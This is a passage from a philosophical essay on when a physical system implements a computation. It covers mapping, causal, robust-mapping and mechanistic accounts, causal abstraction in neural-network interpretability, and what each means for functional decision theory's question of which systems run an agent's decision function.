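Searle's premise doesn't establish his conclusion about the wall on its own, either, because something can depend on observers without being up to them. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, defends the simple mapping account and agrees that computation depends on an observer, but he compares it to being a table. Human practices determine what counts as a table, yet it can be objectively true or false that a thing meets the criteria. Schweizer rests his case on the weaker claim that every physical system has very many computational interpretations. He thinks even two would show that there is no fact about which computation the system is really performing. That doesn't seem to follow, since the system might be performing both, just as a woman who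 raises her arm may be stretching and hailing a taxi at the same time.

### Can one accept the result and carry on?

In *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism?*, Curtis-Trudel argues that computational descriptions could be informative even if every system implemented every computation. He borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. The same pile of playing cards is fifty-two cards or one deck, and with stranger units it could be almost any number. Nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because a person who asks "how many?" has usually settled what she wants to count, so the other numbers are irrelevant to her question. Curtis-Trudel thinks scientists can likewise have good reasons to choose one computational description of a brain or a circuit, even if others are also true of it.

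This helps with the agent's twin, but less with the market. The payoffs depend on which button the twin presses, so the agent has a good reason to read the presses as "cooperate" and "defect" according to the wiring. Under functional decision theory, she has to consider her function wherever anything computes it. If a system computes a function only relative to a description, she can't do this until she knows which descriptions to use. Two people can count the pile as fifty-two cards and as one deck without disagreeing, but two agents who describe the market differently may make different choices in the same dilemma and end up with different amounts of money.

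Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini reply to Curtis-Trudel that the comparison with counting doesn't hold. Once someone has divided the pile into parts, the number of parts is an objective fact about it, but they argue that the mappings behind unlimited pancomputationalism "capture nothing about the physical structure and dynamics of a system". They accept that one system can have several legitimate computational descriptions, but they want physical constraints to determine which are legitimate. If such constraints exist, an agent could dismiss a mapping between her deliberation and the stock market without first deciding what she wanted the description for.

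## Is it a problem if everything computes something?

Most philosophers who want to exclude Putnam's rock keep the mapping but restrict which mappings count. On the simple mapping account, all that matters is what the rock actually did over some period. The usual restrictions add requirements about what it would have done in other conditions, what caused its changes of state, or which of its states can share a label. These stop the rock from running every automaton, but under most of them it still computes something.

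### Four restrictions on mappings

The mapping for the warming rock paired its temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3 with 0, 1, 0 and 1. On a *counterfactual* account, the link between one state and the next must also hold in circumstances that didn't arise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rock doesn't meet this requirement, because whether it goes from T to T+1 depends on things like whether it is morning or evening, while the automaton goes from 0 to 1 at any time of day.

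On a *causal* account, being in one state must cause the system to enter the next. Being at temperature T doesn't cause the rock to reach T+1, because the sun warms it. On a *dispositional* account, which Colin Klein defends, the change must manifest a disposition of the system, as a glass manifests its fragility when it breaks. A rock at T has no disposition to get warmer. These accounts usually agree, since most philosophers think causes and dispositions support counterfactuals. They may differ when one event reliably precedes another without causing it, as a falling barometer precedes a storm.

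Peter Godfrey-Smith instead suggests restricting how states are grouped, so that the physical states that stand for one computational state must be physically similar. The mapping for the rock groups T with T+2 but leaves out T+1, which is closer to each of them than they are to each other. Similarity comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much is enough. Some real computers might also fail a strict version, since a 1 may be an electric charge in a laptop's memory and a magnetised patch on its disk. But the restriction applies within a system, so it doesn't stop a silicon twin from matching a human agent.

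Before deciding anything, a functional decision theorist can use the restrictions of a counterfactual account to dismiss the machine whose button has jammed at "cooperate", because it would have cooperated whatever the payoffs were. She can also dismiss the stock market that happened to match her deliberation, because if a refinery had caught fire that afternoon, prices would have moved differently and no longer matched.

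The restriction can't be too strict, though, because a fire alarm would interrupt her twin as well. Chalmers requires the right transition in all, or perhaps most, situations where the system is in the relevant state, and he leaves open whether to set aside extraordinary circumstances.

Some philosophers of mind doubt that counterfactuals should matter at all. Chalmers mentions an argument by Tim Maudlin about systems with idle parts. Blocking a connection that a system isn't using would make some counterfactuals about it false, but it is hard to believe that this could change what the system experiences. Even if this is a good objection to computational theories of consciousness, it doesn't apply to decision theory, because the agent wants to know what her twin would do in cases that may never arise, and an idle connection can affect that.

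### Combinatorial-state automata

Requiring a system to support counterfactuals doesn't rule out every construction like Putnam's. Chalmers shows this with a system that contains a *clock*, which goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, which stays wherever someone sets it.

A diver's watch has both a clock and a dial, since its hands keep moving and its outer ring stays where the wearer turns it. The watch can implement an automaton that alternates between A and B if it starts in A, and between C and D if it starts in C. We pair the successive positions of the hands with A, B, A, B and so on when the ring is at its first mark, and with C, D, C, D and so on when it is at its second. The ring may never have been at the second mark, but if someone had turned it there, the watch would have gone through the states paired with C and D, as the automaton requires.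 Chalmers proves that every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, provided the clock and dial have enough states. He concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind.

Inputs make the construction harder, because the watch carries on in the same way whatever input it receives. But a system that records all its inputs is in a different state after each sequence of them, so we can again pair each state with the state the automaton would be in after the same inputs. If we add a dial and a recorder to the simple box that always shows zero, it implements the machine that tests numbers for primality and then shows zero regardless of the result, which Chalmers finds "quite counterintuitive".

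His solution is to describe the machine as a *combinatorial-state automaton*, in which each state is a list of substates [S1, S2, ..., Sn]. The table gives the next value of each substate, which may depend on all the others and on the input. A physical system implements the automaton only if it has a distinct physical region for each substate and the regions would cause one another to change as the table requires, whatever combination of states they were in.

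This requirement is hard to satisfy because the same parts appear in many combinations. Take an automaton with 100 parts, each either 0 or 1. Someone constructing a mapping for it can choose only 200 groups of physical states, two for each region. But the table covers all of the roughly 1.3 × 10^30 combinations of values, and the same 200 groups have to give the right result for every one. Putnam's construction avoids this difficulty by choosing a separate group of whole-rock states for each state of the whole machine.

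The regions must be distinct for the same reason. Otherwise someone could define "part 1 is 0" to mean that the whole rock is in one of the states paired with a machine state in which part 1 is 0. The parts would then be labels for states of the whole rock, and Putnam's method would work again.

Chalmers admits that his definition still lets in some strange systems. If every region stores a complete record of what every region contained one step earlier, a mapping can again assign any values. But a three-part system of this kind triples in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size, so no such system is likely to exist. He would still like to exclude such systems, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition.

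Chalmers's definition may also exclude too much. Ordinary computers use virtual memory, which moves data wherever there is free space, so one part of a program's state may have no fixed region. An agent who applied the definition strictly might therefore defect against a twin running on an ordinary computer. For such cases, Chalmers suggests a two-stage definition, in which the computer implements a more complicated automaton that has a purely mathematical relation to the original.

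### Limited pancomputationalism

Chalmers accepts that even a rock computes something, since every system implements a trivial automaton with one state, and most implement one with two. On this view, called *limited pancomputationalism*, every physical system performs at least one computation, but its objective properties determine which ones. Only a small fraction of systems implement any given complex automaton.

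Matthias Scheutz accepts a version of the view too, but he thinks causal restrictions achieve little until someone restricts the grouping of physical states. Shagrir illustrates the problem with Christopher Moore's result that a single particle bouncing between mirrors can embody a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, if one reads the tape and the instructions from the binary digits of the particle's position. Scheutz therefore takes the groups from an established physical theory, such as the theory of electrical circuits. Relative to those groups, one automaton captures the system's whole causal structure, and the system implements only automata no more complex than that one. A rock might then implement a complicated automaton relative to quantum mechanics but only very simple ones relative to a theory of larger objects.

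Shagrir objects that this helps computer scientists more than philosophers of mind. An engineer can choose circuit theory because it suits her purposes, but a philosopher who wants to explain minds by computation can't describe brains in a favourable theory and rocks in an unfavourable one just because brains have minds. A decision theorist would make a similar mistake if she described her twin by its choices and the market by its atoms because she thought only the twin was making her decision. She would be assuming what she wanted to find out.

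Critics of limited pancomputationalism object that it seems odd for a rock to compute in the same sense as a laptop, since engineers work hard to build devices that compute reliably. The claim that thinking is computation also seems less interesting if everything computes. The usual reply is that explanations depend on *which* computation a system performs. To explain why a laptop puts names in alphabetical order, we need to know that it is sorting a list, not just that it computes.

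Another objection is that one system satisfies many computational descriptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Piccinini points out that a modeller can divide a galaxy or a brain into cells of different sizes and use different time steps and rules. The limited pancomputationalist seems committed to saying that the brain performs all the resulting computations at once. She can accept this or look for one privileged description, perhaps at a fundamental physical level.

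### When is a computing rock harmless?

A decision theorist can accept limited pancomputationalism more easily than a philosopher of mind can, because she doesn't need computing to set some physical systems apart from the rest. When she imagines her decision function returning a different output, she has no reason to imagine any change in a rock that implements a one-state automaton.

Whether ordinary objects compute her function depends on how much of it she writes down. Suppose she summarises it as "cooperate if the other player is like me, and otherwise defect". A lamp with a switch computes that too, if "switch on" means "like me" and "lamp on" means "cooperate". The switch causes the lamp to light, and would do so on other occasions. The summary is one of only four functions from a yes-or-no input to one of two outputs, so unrelated systems very often compute the same one. She should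 therefore use the whole function. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, it takes a probability distribution, a graph and observations, and a lamp with one switch has far too few states to represent them.

But having many inputs isn't enough. Suppose her choice depends on ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible inputs, and she cooperates for exactly half of them. Suppose also that a lamp has ten switches, but only one of them controls it, so the lamp is on in 512 of the 1,024 settings. If we can pair settings with inputs however we like, we can pair those 512 settings with the 512 inputs for which she cooperates. The lamp's state then matches her choice for every input. Counterfactual and causal restrictions don't exclude the lamp, because the switch does control it. A similarity restriction doesn't exclude it either, because each input corresponds to a single setting.

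A rule like Chalmers's, that each part of the abstract description needs its own physical part, excludes this lamp. Under such a rule, each switch must stand for one of the ten facts, so the lamp can match only an agent whose choice depends on a single fact. There are about 1.8 × 10^308 functions from ten yes-or-no facts to "cooperate" or "defect". We can still choose which switch stands for which fact, and which way round to read each switch and the lamp, but those choices match any one device to at most 7.4 billion of the functions. So even a decision theorist who cares only about functions, not algorithms, needs a mapping that preserves the structure of the inputs.

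The objection about many descriptions still applies to her, because she can also be described in many ways. If she describes herself very coarsely, lamps count as instances of her function. If she describes herself neuron by neuron, only a perfect duplicate counts, so she would defect against a twin who reasons the same way but has slightly different neurons. Under limited pancomputationalism, she still has to choose a description between these extremes.

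### The robust mapping account

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini, who rejected Curtis-Trudel's comparison with counting cards, think that rocks don't compute at all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their *robust mapping account* (2024), a system implements a computation only if it meets three conditions:

1. The system has parts whose physical states map onto every value of every variable in the computation.
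2. If two physical states map onto two computational states, the transition between the physical states maps onto the transition between the computational ones.
3. Each physical state that maps onto a computational state is exactly as informative about the course of the computation as that computational state is.

The rock fails the third condition. Someone who knows only that the automaton is in state 0 can't tell whether this is the first or second 0 in 0101, but if she also knows that the rock is at T+2, she can tell that it is the second. If she had thought the two equally likely, the thermometer reading adds one bit of information that the computational state didn't contain. In Putnam's seven-minute construction, the state *a* covers four different minutes, so knowing the rock's exact condition adds two bits.

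In a well-designed memory chip, by contrast, any voltage in the range that counts as 1 should give the same information about what the computer will do. But in some kinds of memory the charge slowly leaks away, so a very precise reading might reveal how recently the computer wrote or refreshed the value. The condition must then either allow a little extra information or restrict which physical differences count.

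Anderson and Piccinini argue that any mapping that meets their conditions also satisfies the earlier restrictions, because it respects causes and counterfactuals and groups similar states together. The first condition also seems to exclude the lamp with nine idle switches, because no particular switch corresponds to any of the ten facts under the mapping that makes the lamp match the agent.

They also reject limited pancomputationalism. Even in a circuit built to compute, a mapping from microscopic states to computational ones has to ignore much of the causal structure. If a computational description can't mirror a computer's microscopic causal structure, they argue, it certainly can't mirror a rock's. This counts against the view that every physical process is a computation simply because it has a causal structure. It less clearly refutes Chalmers, who never claimed that a one-state automaton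 captures everything going on in a rock. A functional decision theorist doesn't have to take sides, because the rock isn't an instance of her function on either view.

### Finding an algorithm in a neural network

Researchers who study artificial neural networks face the same problem. A network learns from examples, so nobody writes down the algorithm it uses, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to discover it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers a theory of how an algorithm can describe a network, and compares the task to studying the weather or an economy, which also consist of vast numbers of connected variables. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt this theory as an account of implementation and regard it as a precise version of Chalmers's idea that a physical system implements a computation by mirroring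 its causal structure.

One of their examples is a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm first works out whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and finally compares the two results. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers can intervene on it:

1. Give the network two matching pairs, for which the right answer is "yes".
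2. Give it another input whose first pair doesn't match, and record the activity that supposedly carries the result for the first pair.
3. Run the original input again, but replace that activity with the recording.
4. The algorithm would now have "different" for the first pair and "same" for the second, so it would answer "no". Check whether the network does too.

The proportion of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

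A network rarely stores each result in its own separate group of neurons. In earlier work on this task, Geiger and other collaborators found no direct match between groups of neurons and the algorithm's variables, but they found a match after rotating the space of possible neuron activities. A rotation is a simple way to redescribe the same activity with different variables. It is *linear*, meaning roughly that each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones. The theory of causal abstraction also allows more complicated redescriptions, and it doesn't determine how complicated they can be.

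In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that the method becomes trivial if it allows arbitrarily complicated redescriptions, because every algorithm for a task then perfectly matches any network that performs the task. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs could in principle be listed, that every layer of the network keeps all the information about the input, that for each possible output every layer has some state that would lead to it, and that the steps of the algorithm fit into the network in the right order. The second assumption works much like the recorder in Chalmers's example. Since each input leaves the layer in a different state, a complicated enough redescription can match that state to whatever the algorithm would be doing with that input.

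Geiger and colleagues call this an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, because it applies to accounts that already require causal structure and separate variables. But it is closer to Putnam's weaker result than to his claim about rocks, since the theorem covers only networks that already give the right outputs. It doesn't show that a stock market is an instance of anyone's decision function. Like Putnam's weaker result, though, it is a problem for a decision theorist who cares about the algorithm, because she can't use unrestricted causal abstraction to distinguish a twin who reasons as she does from one who reaches the same choices in another way.

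### Untrained networks that seem to run algorithms

The experiments go further than the theorem, because some of the networks couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues first trained a small three-layer network on the matching task until it was right more than 99% of the time. With linear redescriptions, accuracy on the intervention tests fell substantially in the third layer, but with more complicated, non-linear redescriptions it was close to perfect in every layer. They then tested an untrained network with random connections, and accuracy on the intervention tests still reached more than 80% with the most complicated redescription.

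They also tested Pythia, a family of research language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical test sentence was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses the name based on the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, yet models of every size matched the algorithm in 100% of the intervention tests before any training. The largest model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but under a sufficiently complicated redescription it matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training.

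The redescription presumably accounts for most of the success in these cases. An untrained model's activity still carries information about the sentence, and the researchers train the redescription to turn that information into interventions that produce the right name. Without those interventions, the model doesn't produce it. Someone who played a prisoner's dilemma against the model would face whatever it output on its own, whether or not such a redescription existed.

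Two results suggest that matching is harder in practice than in theory. For an algorithm that copies the first object and works out everything else in one step, accuracy stayed at about 50%, which is what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their redescriptions weren't complicated enough to match this algorithm. Accuracy was also low when they trained a redescription on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another.

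Sutter and colleagues call the general problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear redescriptions may miss algorithms that a network really uses, but if they allow any redescription, they find algorithms everywhere. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a redescription's accuracy against its complexity, and they advise researchers to decide case by case.

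### Does generalisation solve the problem?

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the match needs a very complicated redescription. We can still use such a match to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables, and they think a minimal notion of implementation should require no more. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. A good explanation should also let us predict what a system will do in new situations.

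They imagine a child who succeeds at the matching task with shapes and faces. If she uses the general algorithm, she should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, the algorithm didn't describe her ability. Similarly, a redescription that works only for the names in its training data is useless for other names.

A decision theorist can usefully test a mapping on cases that weren't used to choose it. An agent may have seen her twin face a hundred dilemmas, and with enough freedom she could find a mapping that fits all of them. To guard against this, she can choose the mapping using fifty of the cases and check it on the other fifty. If it fails on those, she has little reason to rely on it in the dilemma she now faces. The test requires her to fix the mapping before she checks it, which Putnam's construction doesn't allow.

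The test doesn't give her a complete criterion, though. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on redescriptions to vary with the kind of system, the task and the purpose of the explanation. Like Curtis-Trudel's proposal, this suits scientists better than it suits an agent, who can't leave out an instance of her function merely because mentioning it wouldn't help explain anything.

Errors create a further difficulty. Suppose a network follows the matching algorithm except that it wrongly treats one pair of different objects as the same. On Geiger and colleagues' account, the network strictly speaking implements a different algorithm instead, one that differs only for that pair, and implements it perfectly. They suggest that the original algorithm might still explain the network better, because it is simpler or because the larger system around the network treats the answer as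 a mistake and tends to correct it. The agent has the same problem with a twin who presses the wrong button one time in ten. A mapping can record everything the twin does and would do, but the mapping alone doesn't determine that the wrong presses are mistakes.

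## What makes a system a computer on the mechanistic account?

To call the twin's wrong presses mistakes, we need to know what she was supposed to do. Gualtiero Piccinini's *mechanistic account* of computers also relies on what a system is supposed to do, since it says that a physical system computes only if computing is one of the things it is for. According to Shagrir, who defends a rival view, many philosophers have adopted the mechanistic account in recent years.

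In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini (2007) lists what he wants from a theory of computation. Which computations a system performs should be a matter of fact, and the theory should allow for a system computing wrongly. It should classify calculators as computing systems and exclude planetary systems, hurricanes and digestive systems. He regards lookup tables as a borderline case that the best theory of the clear cases can decide. He also wants the theory not to appeal to meaning, because he thinks a system can compute whether or not its states represent anything.

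*Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (Maley 2023) sets out the definition from Piccinini's 2015 book and then criticises it. The definition, slightly condensed, is that a physical computing system is a mechanism with teleological functions, one of which is to process vehicles according to a rule. The rule must be sensitive only to differences between portions of the vehicles along specific dimensions of variation.

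### Mechanisms and what they are for

A *mechanism* is a set of parts whose organised activities produce some phenomenon. To explain how the heart moves blood, a biologist describes its chambers and valves, what each does and how they are connected. Many mechanisms aren't for anything. Pigments and genes explain why some people have green eyes, but Maley points out that green eyes have no purpose. Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, gives the example of the water cycle, which changes but doesn't malfunction if a growing city reduces evaporation.

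A *teleological function* is what a part or system is for. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Whether a heart is working well or failing therefore depends on whether it pumps, regardless of the noise it makes.

Philosophers disagree about where such functions come from. On *selected-effects* theories, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander defend, hearts are for pumping because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, and so explains why animals have hearts today. On *goal-based* theories, hearts are for pumping because pumping now contributes to an organism's goals, which include survival and reproduction.

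Piccinini stayed neutral between these theories in 2007 but later adopted a goal-based one. Fuentes reports in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms* that, on this theory, things of a certain type have a function if performing it is one of their causal roles and regularly contributes to a goal of organisms. The contribution only has to be regular, so a stopped heart still has the function of pumping. The theory also covers artefacts, which serve the goals of the people who make or use them, including goals that have little to do with survival, such as getting a tax return right.

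In *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Piccinini wants to ground claims about purpose in current causal powers, which are ordinary facts about the world. A selected-effects theory instead requires evolutionary history, which scientists often don't know. The two kinds of theory also give different answers about a thing that formed by accident and has no such history.

### Vehicles and rules

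In the same discussion, Piccinini describes a *vehicle* as a physical variable, such as the voltage on a wire, whose values can enter a system, be changed by it and leave it. A vehicle is *medium-independent* if its definition doesn't mention the material that carries it.

Fuentes explains this with two of Piccinini's examples. A mousetrap can use a spring, a laser that triggers a falling cage, or a hole hidden under a piece of cloth, but it always has to act on a mouse. A device that raises one number to the power of another is less constrained, because its inputs and outputs, as well as its parts, can be made of many materials, provided they can take enough distinguishable values.

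Coelho Mollo treats this freedom of material as a matter of degree. Only a diamond can scratch a sapphire. A corkscrew can be metal, wood or plastic, as long as it is rigid enough to pull a cork. Computing systems are the least restricted, since the only requirement is on their *degrees of freedom*, the ways in which they can vary.

A *rule* pairs inputs, and perhaps internal states, with outputs. Piccinini requires the rule to apply to all the relevant inputs and to depend on what those inputs are. A generator of truly random digits doesn't compute, because no rule determines which digit comes next. Some automatic looms don't compute either, even though they follow a program, because they perform the same operations whatever inputs they receive.

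### A four-digit adder

A circuit that adds two four-digit binary numerals meets all these conditions. Suppose it receives 0110 and 0011, which stand for 6 and 3. On each wire, a voltage between −0.5 and 0.5 volts counts as 0, and one between 4.5 and 5.5 volts counts as 1.

The smallest computing parts of the circuit are *logic gates*, which take one or two digits and return one digit. Two gates side by side form a *half-adder*, which adds a pair of digits. One gate returns 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, which gives the sum digit. The other returns 1 only when both inputs are 1, which gives the carry.

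| Input digits | Sum digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 1 |

The circuit works from right to left:

1. It adds 0 and 1, which gives 1 with no carry.
2. It adds 1 and 1, which gives 0 and carries 1.
3. It adds 1 and 0 and the carried 1, which gives 0 and carries 1.
4. It adds 0 and 0 and the carried 1, which gives 1.

The output is 1001, or 9. To include a carry, the circuit uses a second half-adder, which adds the carry to the first half-adder's sum digit. Another gate passes on a carry if either half-adder produces one.

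The wiring determines which digit is which, because each wire leads to a different part of the circuit. Timing also matters, because if the carry from the second step arrives too late for the third, the circuit's output for 6 plus 3 is 0101, which is 5 instead of 9. A wire that goes from 0 to 5 volts passes through 2.5 volts, which isn't a digit. The circuit's parts must be synchronised so that one part's intermediate voltages don't affect the other parts.

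Piccinini uses such details to explain why some groupings of physical states are better than others. Putnam could group the rock's states however he liked, but in the adder, 4.7 and 5.2 volts belong together because every gate responds to them the same way. This explanation doesn't require the voltages to stand for numbers. Piccinini takes the circuit's "addition" to be an operation on strings of numerals, which the circuit would perform even if nobody had ever used the numerals to count.

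### Planets, rocks and stomachs

A planetary system fails the first test because it has no function. The motions of its parts explain eclipses, but it wouldn't be malfunctioning if the eclipses stopped. Piccinini adds that it has no inputs of the right kind. The planets' starting positions don't qualify, though a physicist might call them an input, because they don't enter the system from outside and later leave it.

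The rock that warms in the morning sun has no function either. Someone could use it as a paperweight, but its function would then be to hold down paper, which it does by being heavy. No part of the rock responds one way to T and T+2 and another way to T+1 and T+3, so nothing in it corresponds to the sequence 0101.

A stomach has a function and turns inputs into outputs, but it doesn't count as a computer because its vehicles aren't medium-independent. Digestion depends on whether food consists of carbohydrates, fats or proteins, and it couldn't be performed on a pattern of voltages. Piccinini also argues that mouthfuls of food don't form strings. Swapping two digits in a numeral usually changes the adder's output, but eating the bread before the soup makes little difference to digestion, because the stomach soon mixes them. He regards this as an empirical claim that a future science of digestion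 could in principle disprove.

The stock market that happened to match an agent's deliberation may well be a computing mechanism, since it takes in orders and returns prices according to rules. But its function is to match buyers with sellers. The correspondence between its prices and her reasoning would contribute nothing to anyone's goals, so the market wouldn't be computing her decision function. On the mechanistic account, she can therefore dismiss the coincidence even if the market is a computer.

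### Wrong sums

Piccinini says that a mechanism *miscomputes* if it is computing a function f on an input i and returns something other than f(i). On a purely causal account, a calculator that displays 7337 as the sum of 6288 and 1048 has correctly computed a function other than addition. On the mechanistic account, it has failed to compute addition, because adding is what it is for.

Piccinini, in *The Importance of Miscomputation*, gives the example of the Pentium processor, which Intel had to recall because the chip got some calculations wrong. He argues that mapping accounts can't explain what the problem was, because some mapping will fit whatever a chip does. He also distinguishes miscomputing from misrepresenting. If a shopkeeper types in the wrong prices, her till can add them correctly and still show the wrong total.

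The Pentium is a harder case for Piccinini's theory of functions than he suggests. The fault was in the design, so no chip of that version ever got the affected calculations right. If the function of a type of chip has to be something that chips of that type do, it isn't obvious why getting those calculations right was part of their function. Piccinini could appeal to what Intel's engineers intended, or to a broader type that includes processors without the fault. People have no designers, so for a twin who always defects when she is tired, he could appeal only to a broader type.

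*Miscomputing Individualistically* makes a different criticism, aimed at Piccinini's claim that a computing mechanism miscomputes whenever it malfunctions. A calculator with a dead battery malfunctions, but it doesn't miscompute, because it isn't computing anything. The related paper *How to Explain Miscomputation* puts the principle as "To miscompute is to compute." It distinguishes the computation a system performs, which depends on the system itself, from the computation it ought to perform, which depends partly on its surroundings. On this view, the faulty calculator computes a function close to addition when it ought to compute addition, and the causal and mechanistic descriptions are both correct.

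An agent in the prisoner's dilemma needs to know both what her opponent is meant to compute and how reliably it does so, because her payoff depends on what it does. Suppose her opponent is a machine built to compute her own decision function, and its button jams at "defect". Computing her function is still what the machine is for, just as pumping is still what a stopped heart is for. If she counted it as an instance of her function for that reason, she would cooperate and get nothing.

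### How can a function ignore the material?

Coelho Mollo defends the mechanistic account, but he thinks two parts of the definition seem to conflict. Things get their functions from what they cause, or from what earlier things of their kind caused. What a thing can cause depends on its material. For example, a heart made of the wrong material wouldn't pump. It is therefore unclear how a brain could have the function of processing vehicles whose material doesn't matter.

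A thermometer regularly transforms heat into the height of a column of mercury, and cell membranes transform physical quantities in a regular way too, so having this function can't be what distinguishes computers from other systems. Specifying particular quantities, such as voltages in silicon, would exclude thermometers and membranes. But then a brain couldn't perform the same computation as a chip, and a functional decision theorist could no longer count her silicon twin as running her algorithm. Coelho Mollo also refuses to give up teleological functions, because without them he couldn't explain why weather systems don't compute or how a calculator can make a mistake.

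His own answer is that in some cases the material makes no difference to what a system contributes. An engineer who wants an adder starts with a diagram of its gates and then looks for materials that will realise it. Adders built from vacuum tubes and from transistors serve her purpose equally well, apart from differences in speed, size and power.

Nobody designed the brain, so for brains Coelho Mollo relies on functionalism, the view that a system's organisation matters rather than its material. If surgeons replaced a person's neurons with other components that affected one another in the same pattern and had the same connections to her eyes and muscles, she would get by as well as before, provided the new parts were fast and small enough. He concludes that this pattern gives the brain its function. A stomach is different, because a replacement would still have to break down food.

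He accepts that his account of natural computing systems is only as plausible as functionalism. But a decision theorist may not need all of functionalism, since the replacement components would have to preserve only the person's choices, not her conscious experience.

### Maley's dilemma

Maley, who earlier worked with Piccinini on the goal-based theory of functions, argues that the mechanistic account can't use medium independence to define computation. He thinks the account fails whether we find the rule a system follows and then check which properties it is sensitive to, or start with an abstractly defined rule and look for systems that follow it.

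Maley calls the first approach "Rules-First" and tests it on a cylinder lock. The key raises a row of pins, and the cylinder turns only if every pin is at the right height. The input is a sequence of heights, and the output is open or shut. The key's colour, temperature and metal don't matter. The lock is a mechanism whose function is to respond to keys in this way, so it meets the definition of a computing system. According to Maley, so do lawn sprinklers, torque wrenches and bicycle gears. We can't exclude locks by saying that they aren't for computing, because the definition was supposed to explain what computing is.

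The lock's dependence on a particular physical property, height, also doesn't distinguish it from neurons, which depend on voltage. Piccinini and Sonya Bahar argued that neural signals are medium-independent, partly on the grounds that a silicon circuit could produce the same patterns. Maley replies that this shows only that different materials can produce the signals. Corkscrews can also be made of different materials, yet Piccinini holds that they are medium-dependent.

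On the other approach, "MI-First", the adder computes because engineers built it to follow an abstract rule. But nobody wrote such a rule for the brain. Neuroscientists discover how voltages change in neurons, but they never find a definition that makes the material irrelevant. We could stipulate that a brain follows an abstract rule, but then the account wouldn't help us discover which natural systems compute.

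The first horn is worse for a philosopher of computation than for a decision theorist, who can accept that a lock computes whether a key fits, just as she can accept that a rock implements a one-state automaton. The second horn is a serious problem for the decision theorist, because if natural systems never compute, a human agent isn't an instance of their own decision function, although a computer simulation of that human might be.

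Maley's remedy is to require representation as well as mechanism. Cars contain differential gears, which let the wheels on either side turn at different speeds in a bend. Old mechanical computers used the same kind of gears to do arithmetic. Maley thinks the gears computed only in the computer, because their rotation stood for a number there and not in the car. A mechanist could say instead that only the computer's gears have the function of doing arithmetic, but she would have to explain what having that function involves beyond turning at the right speeds.

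### Fuentes's defence

Fuentes replies to Maley using a stricter notion of medium independence, taken from Piccinini's 2020 book. It requires that both the mechanism and its vehicles be realisable in several ways, and that the realisations differ in properties that matter to how the mechanism works. A cylinder lock fails this test because a lock that responded to magnetism instead of shape wouldn't be a cylinder lock.

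However, Fuentes also considers describing the lock more broadly, as a device that opens for one pattern and no other. A magnetic card reader is then another realisation of the same device, and he accepts that the lock computes under this description. He doesn't think this ruins the account, because it still excludes the sprinkler. A sprinkler turns faster or slower depending on the water pressure, but it waters the lawn over a wide range of speeds, so its function isn't to match speeds to pressures.

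This is a partial defence at best. Some of Maley's other examples are more like the lock than the sprinkler, since it matters to a mechanic that her torque wrench responds at the right torque. The verdict on the lock also depends on how broadly we describe its function, and the broad and narrow descriptions both seem true of it. Unless something makes one description the right one, whether the lock computes is less a matter of fact than Piccinini wanted.

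Fuentes's positive proposal is more useful to a decision theorist. A half-adder made of transistors and one made of vacuum tubes are physically different mechanisms, but they are the same *higher-order mechanism* because they consist of the same gates connected in the same way. If we also ignore the gates and keep only the table of inputs and outputs, we have the function, which other arrangements could compute too.

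This gives mechanistic versions of both ideas functional decision theorists have used. Two systems run the same algorithm, in Levinstein and Soares's sense, if they are the same higher-order mechanism. They compute the same function, as Yudkowsky and Soares require, if both have the purpose of producing the same outputs from the same inputs. A machine that looks up its choices in an enormous table could compute the same function as another system without running the same algorithm. But one can analyse a digital computation into logic gates or into the cells of a grid that change according to their neighbours' states, so the basic components depend on the choice of formalism. Whether two systems count as the same higher-order mechanism may also depend on that choice.

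### Functions from a point of view

Coelho Mollo mentions Joe Dewhurst's proposal as an exception, because it keeps the mechanisms but gives up teleological functions. Dewhurst suspects that Piccinini's theory is circular. To know what a part contributes to an organism's survival, we have to know what it does, but on the mechanistic account, we can't identify the mechanism until we know what it is for. We can escape the circle with a heart because anyone can see roughly that it pumps, but it's much less obvious that a group of neurons computes, or which function it computes.

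The objection is about how people discover functions, and a part could have a function that nobody can discover. But an agent has to identify what runs her algorithm before she acts, so such a function wouldn't help her.

Dewhurst borrows his alternative from the philosopher of science Carl Craver, who holds that a part has a function only relative to an explanatory perspective. The heart is a pump for someone explaining how blood circulates, and it might be a metronome for someone explaining why a baby breathes in time with its mother's heartbeat. Once we choose a perspective, the physical structure limits what we can say. Suppose a chip responds to 2.5 volts exactly as it does to 0 volts. We can count those two voltages as one digit, but we can't group 2.5 volts with 5 volts, because the chip responds to them differently. A wall contains no parts that regularly transform stable states in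 this way, so Dewhurst can deny that it runs WordStar.

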